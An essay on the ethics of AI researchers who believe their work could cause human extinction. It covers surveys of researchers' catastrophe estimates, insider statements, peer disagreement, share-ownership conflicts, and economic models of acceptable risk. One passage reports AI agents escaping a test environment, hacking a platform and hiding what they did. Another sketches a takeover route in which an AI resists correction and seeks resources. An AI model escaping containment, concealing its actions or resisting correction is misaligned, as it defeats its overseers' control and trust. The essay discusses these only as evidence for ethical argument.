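# Ethics for AI researchers who believe their work could cause a catastrophe

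## Who believes their own work could end in catastrophe?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think their field has a real chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The probability a person gives to that outcome is their catastrophe estimate. Insiders call it p(doom), which Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes as shorthand for a best guess. Researchers who hold this belief face an ethical question because their own work may increase or reduce the danger. They have to consider whether they may continue, and whether they should turn down certain tasks, warn the public, or resign.

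An AI researcher who gives the field a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, yet keeps working in it, is doing something that would be hard to understand in most trades. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. The comparison is a bit harsh, because Boeing could remove the danger from its aircraft by grounding them, whereas an AI company that stops leaves its rivals running. It is also too gentle, because passengers can refuse to board a plane, but people can't opt out of the risk from AI.

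Researchers can believe their work could end in catastrophe and continue it without outright contradiction. They might think that their work lowers the chance of catastrophe, that someone else would do it anyway, or that the benefits are worth the risk. They might also not think about it very often. Which of these reasons are sound is a moral question, but one can try to measure how many researchers hold the belief and how strongly.

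### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has made the longest-running attempt to find out, surveying machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to every author it can reach from leading publication venues, describes the topic only as something like the future of AI progress, pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders. The team drew on two conferences in 2022, and from 2023 it drew on six venues and wrote to around 20,000 people.

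Each respondent sees one of three versions of a question, picked at random. The general version is about how likely the respondent thinks it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third keeps the general cause but adds a 100-year limit. Every respondent also gets a separate question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

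| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was higher, at 10%, for the wording about loss of control. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than the general one. Different people answered the two wordings, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy suggests that the second digit of these numbers means very little.

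AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. When the three wordings are pooled, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

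The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, probably because of a modest shift in opinion. People answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next when a modest share of respondents change their answers. Only 51% gave an answer of 10% or higher, so the median barely reached 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% for the general question in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the 2023 figure from the earlier survey.

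The spread of answers matters more for ethics than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the 2024 survey were 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. So a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and for many of them the puzzle barely arises. People who see a larger risk can still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and about half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should advance over the next five years: 34% preferred faster global progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

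### What the critics say about the numbers

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invite speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism", and leave unclear what the imagined AI can do or when it would exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that for some questions respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out AI ethics conferences.

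Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think extinction is a live concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. When the 2023 results came out, she said that a general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentages (a remark repeated in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*). In the FAQ she adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this.

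This reply concedes van Erven's point about mechanism and, for present purposes, can afford to. If the survey were a forecast, the lack of a mechanism would be a serious defect. As a record of what researchers believe, it can do without one, because a person who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe has a moral problem whether or not they can describe the steps. (Dietterich's complaint about assumptions also has less force against the three extinction wordings, which don't ask anyone to assume that such machines will arrive.)

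It is harder to tell whether respondents mean the probabilities they write down. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". This made their estimates of the probability of extinction nearly a million times lower. Grace answers that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her answer seems right for the median, but it is less reassuring about how firmly an ordinary respondent holds the belief.

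Grace thinks worried people were probably slightly more likely to reply, but that this bias can't explain the headline result. In 2023, respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. She is more troubled by the question's broad wording, which covers both extinction and disempowerment. Some respondents' written comments suggest that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

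Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may answer "10%" when asked about the risk but spend more time worrying about bias, misinformation or paper deadlines.

### What insiders said in September 2026

The surveys are weakest on the frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general models, where the ethical question is most pressing. These firms have been publishing less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list of researchers, so the surveys probably under-represent their staff. The evidence about what these staff believe is mostly what individuals have chosen to say.

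In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his post: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

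Hubinger's claim is considerably more alarming than the survey median, though the numbers look alike and Nolan calls them close. Hubinger's number covers only extinction within ten years, while the general survey question has no deadline and also counts disempowerment.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, Cognitive Oversight, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is a version of the race argument. His remark about seniority is one insider's impression and isn't based on a count. If it's accurate, there are at least two explanations. Senior staff may know more about unreleased systems, or the people who worried earliest may have joined the safety-minded companies first and been promoted as those companies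 grew. Only the first explanation would give junior colleagues a reason to revise their own estimates. Under either one, the people with the most power to change a company's course would also be the most worried about it.

Other insiders' figures vary widely, and so do the conditions attached to them:

- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50%, with no time limit given, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records. The same paper cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.
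- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and himself calls that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He says that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.
- Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave no percentage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He joined OpenAI's board that same week.

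These views are not a representative sample. Nanda's remarks, for instance, come from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and ended up with a disproportionate number from safety teams. Some people with inside experience are also doubtful. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that claims of AI catastrophe are not.

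The surveys are evidence that Hubinger's post was sincere, though some people took it for marketing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Thousands of researchers, many with no such shares to sell, had already given broadly similar numbers. The numbers may be wrong, but people in the field probably believe them.

### How the job changes the question

AI researchers do jobs that affect the danger in quite different ways. Coxon did capabilities research, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. If more powerful systems could cause the catastrophe, a capabilities researcher who believes in the danger adds to it by doing the job well. To defend the work, they have to appeal to its benefits, to competition, or to the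 claim that a colleague would soon do the same work.

Hubinger and Marks do safety research, which is meant to make AI systems do what people intend or to limit the harm those systems can do. They do this work because they believe in the danger, so the simple form of the puzzle doesn't apply to them. They still have to ask whether their work reduces the risk. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and revenue from better products pays for larger models. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied that safety and capability are inherently in conflict. If they're right, some capabilities work makes systems safer, but some safety work also speeds up the race to build more capable systems.

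Policy staff brief officials, draft the company's rules for itself and argue for or against legislation, but don't build models. A worried policy employee might do more good than any engineer by helping a sound law to pass, or more harm by helping to stall it. Product and support staff (the people who build the applications, sell them, hire the engineers and keep the accounts) contribute less directly to the danger. Their work brings in the money for the next training run, but each of them contributes a small part of it, and an employer can often replace them quickly. Some support jobs are exceptions. A security engineer who keeps thieves from copying a dangerous model, for example, may in effect be doing safety work.

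Academics don't have to defend a company's strategy and usually choose their own problems, so they have fewer excuses. But they publish their results, which any developer can then use, including the least careful one. Their students may also later work for the frontier companies.

A job title is therefore only a first indication of the moral questions a researcher faces. Two people who both estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe can face different questions, depending on whether their work raises or lowers that chance, what would happen if they stopped, and how much say they have over how others use the results.

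### Expected harm, and two ways of judging an act

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Nobody knows how to measure how much one person's work changes the chance of extinction, but if it raised the chance by one in a million, to use an invented figure, the expected harm would be 8,300 deaths. Work that lowered the chance by the same amount would save 8,300 lives in expectation.

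Moral philosophers disagree about how much such a calculation can settle. Consequentialists judge an act by its actual or reasonably expected results, so they think a researcher should stay in a job if staying leads to less expected harm and more expected good than any alternative. Deontologists hold that people also have duties and rights that good overall results don't automatically override. On this view, it may be wrong to expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, even if somebody worse would otherwise have done it.

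Consequentialist arguments depend more on the estimated probability of catastrophe than deontological ones do. If the estimate is ten times too high, the consequentialist's figure for expected harm is also ten times too high. A deontologist may object as strongly to a 1% risk as to a 10% risk, but is unlikely to object as strongly to a one-in-a-trillion risk, since almost everything people do puts someone else at some tiny risk.

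## How far should a researcher trust their own estimate of catastrophe?

A researcher who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is reporting how strongly they believe it will happen, after weighing arguments, analogies and a few years' experience with weaker systems. Another careful person could look at the same material and say 1%. An airline can calculate its accident rate by dividing crashes by flights, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes because there is no record of earlier civilizations that built machines smarter than themselves.

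A judgment of this kind can still guide action, and often it needn't be precise. Suppose a researcher decides that she would leave the field if she put the chance of catastrophe above 3%. If her honest range runs from 5% to 30%, she has her answer and can stop refining the number. If it runs from 0.5% to 30%, she has a strong reason to keep investigating, because what she finds could change what she does. (The 3% is a moral judgment, and no evidence about AI can supply it.)

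### The skeptic's case

Without a track record, people have to estimate the risk by comparison, and their estimate depends largely on which comparison they choose. Every past prediction that a new technology would end the world has failed so far, which makes AI look safe, but other species have often done badly once humans became more capable than they were, which makes AI look very dangerous. No data can settle which comparison is right.

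Skeptics also complain that the danger is vague. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that people on both sides use "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. They distinguish two ways AI could lead to extinction. The first is through accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. In the second, people fail to specify what they want from an AI, and it adopts subgoals such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, rapidly improves itself, resists correction, and is capable enough to succeed.

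A researcher who gives each of those last five steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 8%. At 80% a step the answer is 33%, and at 40% it is 1%. People who differ modestly about each step can therefore differ enormously about the outcome. Spelling out the mechanism doesn't make the number firm, but it does help two people find out where they disagree. (The method has its own bias, because splitting a story into more steps tends to lower the result, and the calculation omits any route that nobody has thought of.)

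Experts also disagree widely, as the AI Impacts surveys showed. An outsider who saw that much disagreement in another field would conclude that its experts didn't know the answer.

Another common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt part of this. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, that gives a researcher no reason to lower their estimate, because a real danger can still distract from other real dangers.

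The skeptic is right that estimates of catastrophe are uncertain, but researchers have a duty of care even without knowing the precise odds. A hunter who sees something move behind a bush mustn't shoot, even though he doesn't know the chance that it's a person. The uncertainty also counts against low estimates, so someone who says that nobody can defend 10% can't then rely on 0.1%.

This reply has a limit, because there has to be some positive reason to take a danger seriously. Otherwise every inventor would have to stop for any disaster somebody could imagine. I think AI comfortably passes that test. A cautious skeptic wouldn't go that far, but there is at least a developed argument and some relevant evidence.

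NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that many tried to hide what they had done. The incident supports some steps of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as the claim that AI systems can act outside their instructions, but it is weak evidence about whether people could recover control from a far more capable system. Evidence this uneven justifies investigation and easy precautions before it justifies giving up a career.

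### When equally informed colleagues disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question when they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that because both have been reliable in the past, the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and treat $45 as about equally likely. Thomas Kelly and others reply that the original evidence still counts, so a person who reasoned well needn't adjust as much as one who made a mistake, although both usually feel they reasoned well.

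Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while nine colleagues who have read the same papers and seen the same test results average 2%. If she treats their average as a single opinion and averages it with her own, she gets 11%. But averaging percentages favors the higher number. She could instead average the odds, which are 1 to 4 for her and 1 to 49 for them. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives 1 to 14, or about 7%.

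A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% while nine colleagues put it at 2%. Splitting the difference gives 11%, but this gives her view as much weight as the other nine combined, which is hard to justify if they really are her peers. Counting all ten people equally gives (20 + 9 × 2) / 10, or 3.8%. That gives the colleagues too much weight if they took their views from the same few senior people. If they amount to only three independent opinions, the average is (20 + 3 × 2) / 4, or 6.5%.

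All of these figures are well below 20%, but the moral problem remains at each of them. If the catastrophe were extinction, even a 3.8% chance would amount to about 315 million expected deaths. The rule also applies in the other direction, so a researcher who estimates 2% when their peers average 20% should raise their estimate.

A researcher should look at her colleagues' individual estimates, not just the average, before she adjusts her own. Nine colleagues average 2% if they all say 2%, but also if eight say zero and one says 18%. In the second case, one colleague nearly agrees with her, and the certainty of the other eight needs explaining. Some colleagues may also be estimating something different, such as the chance of extinction within ten years.

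To judge whether people who disagree with her are her peers, a researcher needs a test that doesn't depend on the dispute, such as how well each person's earlier forecasts turned out. If she rules them out because they disagree, every disagreement will confirm her own view. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, told NDTV that famous people aren't necessarily good forecasters, and cited Andrew Ng's 2015 comparison of killer AI to overpopulation on Mars. The point is fair, but it applies equally to famous people who are alarmed.

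When colleagues ask what she thinks, she should give them her original 20% and her reasons, even if she acts on a lower figure. If everyone reported only their adjusted estimates, the group would soon agree without having learned anything.

### Clifford's shipowner

W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, opened his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* with a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

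Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no excuse, because he came to believe the ship was seaworthy by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Clifford's story of a shipowner who talked himself out of his doubts better fits a researcher whose estimate fell at about the time a job offer arrived than one who says "10%" and goes to work anyway. The owner's consolations all have modern counterparts: earlier models caused no catastrophe, the safety team is very good, and somebody will work it out in time. Any of these could be true, but the researcher should ask whether he would have found them convincing if they had counted against taking the job. The researcher who still says "10%" hasn't talked himself out of anything. He is more like an owner who sends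 the ship out while still thinking it may sink, and he needs some other defense.

Clifford's shipowner could have paid a surveyor to inspect his ship, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Clifford thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. By that standard, a researcher could hold hardly any opinions about AI, yet he would still have to decide whether to keep working on it. William James objected in 1896 that some choices can't wait for proof. His objection doesn't rule out a weaker duty to inquire as far as the stakes justify and not to treat the comfort of an answer as evidence for it.

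Some researchers avoid the question entirely, so they never have to talk themselves out of their doubts. Philosophers discuss such cases as culpable ignorance, in which failing to find out is itself a wrong. In Holly Smith's 1983 example, a doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because he hasn't read the medical journal that describes it. His fault lies in the earlier failure to read. People are usually to blame for such ignorance when they had reason to suspect a danger and could reasonably have looked into it.

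The avoiding researcher meets both conditions. At Anthropic, for example, NDTV counts 94 pages of warnings in the company's 335-page prospectus for investors, including one about an existential threat to humanity. Looking into the risk would take some weeks of reading and a few uncomfortable conversations. No amount of reading will settle the matter, so the duty is to inquire, and a researcher can fulfill it without arriving at the right number. A researcher who estimates the risk at 1% has fulfilled the duty if he reached that figure by studying the arguments for a month, but not if he picked it because it helped him sleep.

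The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did knowing it was wrong, and that such acts are hard to identify. His argument may excuse a new graduate who has never taken the question seriously. It is a weaker excuse for someone who knows he ought to face the question but changes the subject whenever it comes up.

### Whether safety staff should own shares

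In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, announced he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking part of his pay in company shares, arguing that a person who might have to call further training unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

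Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that refusing equity would largely remove it and let outsiders see that it was gone, although an employee could still worry about losing a salary. He weighed this against the good he could do by donating the money, and against his own security, his freedom to fund later projects and his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as his role changed.

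An Anthropic employee who owned shares said that the shares' value hardly affected their decisions, and that they had perhaps never thought about it when arguing for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be doubtful. Another argument for keeping shares was that a warning is more persuasive to colleagues when the person giving it will lose money too.

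Refusing equity seems most important for people who test models for danger or help decide whether to release them. Their judgments are hard for outsiders to check, and a small bias could matter a lot. Carlsmith raised the possibility of replacing these employees' equity with the same amount in cash, which would remove most of the conflict without making safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs. Asking only safety staff to give up equity, with nothing in return, would mean a large pay cut for the people a company most needs to hire.

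Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised the financial stakes of safety decisions for its employees. The company was worth $61.5 billion when it bought back some staff shares in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and about $1.5 trillion when it listed. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two estimates of how many people hold more than $1 million in stock. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 of roughly 5,300 employees do. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold that much in vested shares. Both figures come from models, but even the lower one means that thousands of people could lose a lot of money through a safety decision. An employee with $10 million in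 shares would lose $500,000 if a delayed release lowered the share price by 5%.

Employees also cannot quickly end the conflict by selling their shares. Non-founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after a later earnings report. After that, most must set the number, price and date of a sale in writing well in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These rules make insider trading harder, but a researcher who discovers something alarming may still own most of her shares when she has to decide what to say about it.

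Giving the shares away doesn't necessarily help. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program, and that the company adds three shares for every one a longer-serving employee pledges. Suppose one of these employees has $10 million in stock and pledges half. With the match, $20 million goes to charity, so a 5% fall in the share price costs the charities $1 million and the employee $250,000. If she cares about those charities, she has more reason to protect the share price than a colleague who keeps everything. The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is an even weaker safeguard, because the company's own filing describes it as voluntary and revocable.

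Other developers' staff face the same problem. SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed in June 2026 and reportedly made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees millionaires, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that safety worries made it an "ill-advised moment to go public." But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* notes that OpenAI had already signaled it probably wouldn't be ready to list before 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

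People don't always say what benefits them financially. Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor whose stake is probably worth billions, has repeatedly warned that the company and the field are moving too fast, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). His warning is more credible because it goes against his financial interest.

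### Pressure from colleagues and from critics

The Anthropic employee in the exchange thought that friendships at work, a secure high-status job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings were much stronger pressures than equity. In a company full of worried people, these pressures can push an estimate up. Former Anthropic staff told the columnist who wrote NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* that the company's prevailing view on existential risk was hard to contradict. The columnist is critical of the company and doesn't name these former staff, but their claim is plausible for any close-knit workplace.

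A researcher's company shares and colleagues may also distort beliefs other than her estimate of catastrophe. She can keep a high estimate while becoming too confident that her own company is the right one to handle the danger. That confidence protects her income without requiring her to lower her estimate, so she needs to examine her opinion of her employer as suspiciously as the estimate itself.

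People outside the companies have incentives too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines around the world, and that he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so his work, like that of the people he criticizes, depends partly on how others see the danger.

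None of this suggests that either man is insincere. But a person who leaves with a warning may come to rely on the audience it attracts for friends, invitations or funding, and would then find it awkward to lower their estimate from 20% to 3%. The money is usually far less than Anthropic's employees stand to gain, but people will do a lot to keep their friends' respect. Some outsiders have the opposite incentive. Charities are hoping for gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and this gives them a reason to keep their criticism mild.

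A person's motive for holding a belief is a reason to give less weight to their bare word and to spend more time on their arguments, since the belief could still be true.

### Precautions against motivated reasoning

A researcher can decide in advance what would change her estimate of catastrophe, much as the rules on share sales make employees commit themselves before they know the news. She might write down that she puts the chance at 10%. She would raise it above 20% if a model deceived its testers and her company released it without fixing the problem, and lower it below 5% if outside evaluators reliably caught such deception in two successive generations of models. Beside each condition she writes what she would do, such as changing teams or resigning. She then gives a copy to a friend who owns no AI shares and will ask her about it.

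Such a list works best for clear cases. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said he couldn't name a level of capability at which he would halt development. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve. For unclear cases, a researcher can at least write down whom she will consult and set a deadline for deciding.

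As a precaution, Carlsmith had published many of his views before he joined Anthropic, so that others could see if they drifted. He also planned to stay in touch with people who saw things differently, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose their value. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Any candidate can give a good answer, so living well within one's salary is better evidence of being prepared for that loss.

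Researchers can also test their judgment on questions that will be answered within a year, such as whether a new model will pass a certain test or whether a company will report another escape. Good results wouldn't show that someone can forecast a catastrophe, but repeated overconfidence about next year would be a reason to distrust their confidence about the next decade. Teams can collect everyone's estimates anonymously before discussing them, so that nobody has to contradict the team's prevailing view in public. The estimates will also be more independent, which makes their average more reliable.

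## Is it ever permissible to impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone?

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. They can deflect it, but the attempt has a 10% chance of killing everyone too, and they have no time to find a safer method. Most people would tell them to try. So it can be permissible to impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone, at least when doing so removes a much bigger one.

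AI developers aren't in that position, because nobody has shown that humanity has anything like a 50% chance of dying out soon without advanced AI. The benefits they hope for are mostly medical and economic. Whether such benefits could justify the danger is a question about the AI project as a whole, and it comes before both the question of one researcher's share and the race argument. Even if several companies are each building something dangerous because the others are, we can still ask whether their collective action is permissible.

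### Deaths risked and deaths prevented

A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so an AI that ended death would prevent that many deaths in about fourteen years. Without such an AI, people will presumably go on dying for much longer than that, so a 10% risk looks worth taking if the only alternative is never building it. But developers could also build it later, when they understand it better.

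Suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. Each year of delay would then mean 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of 8 billion people. A year's delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. If a year of safety research would cut a 10% risk by a fifth, to 8%, the delay is well worth it. If each further year cut the remaining risk by a fifth, the yearly reductions would be 2 points, then 1.6, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The sixth is below 0.75, so it would be best to wait five years and then go ahead.

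The assumption that AI will prevent every death is extremely generous. If it prevented one death in ten, a year's delay would only have to cut the risk by 0.075 points. Counting years of life also favors waiting, because the people who die in an ordinary year are older than average. If they lose 20 years each, to use a round figure, and a typical victim of extinction would lose 40, the break-even point falls by half. (This adjustment disappears if AI would make old people young again, since an 80-year-old would then lose as many centuries as a child.)

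Counting future generations changes the answer far more. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the Earth could be home to 10<sup>16</sup> future people, about a million times the present population. If their lives count equally, a year's delay is worth its 60 million deaths even if it cuts the risk of extinction by only one in 170 million. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create people harms them, and would leave future people out of the sum. The delay would then have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, which is still a low bar if safety research is making any real progress.

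### How much danger is it worth accepting to be rich?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses standard economic assumptions to work out when a risk of catastrophe is worth taking. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from the usual 2% a year to 10%, but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year that people use it. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and brings a gain of 10%, so it's worth the risk. If the danger were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 12%, and people should switch the AI off at once.

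As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable to them than getting richer still, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The faster the benefit of extra money shrinks, the sooner they should stop. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this log utility), they should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If extra money adds less well-being than that, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

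In Jones's second model, all the danger comes when people first switch the AI on. The highest acceptable risk is then one minus the ratio of expected well-being without AI to expected well-being with AI that works. Jones calculates this limit for an AI that only makes people richer and for one that also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra money loses its appeal | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
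|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth raises the two lower figures in the middle column only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because extra consumption adds little to the lives of people who are already rich. Jones (2025) gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television in a set of slides. Economists usually consider the two lower rows more realistic, and in those rows a 10% risk is too high if AI brings only wealth but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. The case for running such a risk therefore rests almost entirely on medicine. This is a problem for the companies, because AI already helps researchers design drugs and predict the shapes of proteins, and nobody knows how much of the remaining medical benefit requires a system that could kill everyone.

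Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. But this again assumes that people build AI now or never. If they could build it more safely in thirty years, nearly all of those generations would still live longer.

Jones says his model leaves out delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses, and issued a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden cases in which pausing was best. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, and he accepts that this could lower the acceptable risk.

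Even someone who thinks the risk is worth taking should be willing to pay to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A company can't easily use his first paper to justify the risk while ignoring his second.

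### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom helped persuade many people that advanced AI could end humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless something changes, everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

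His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

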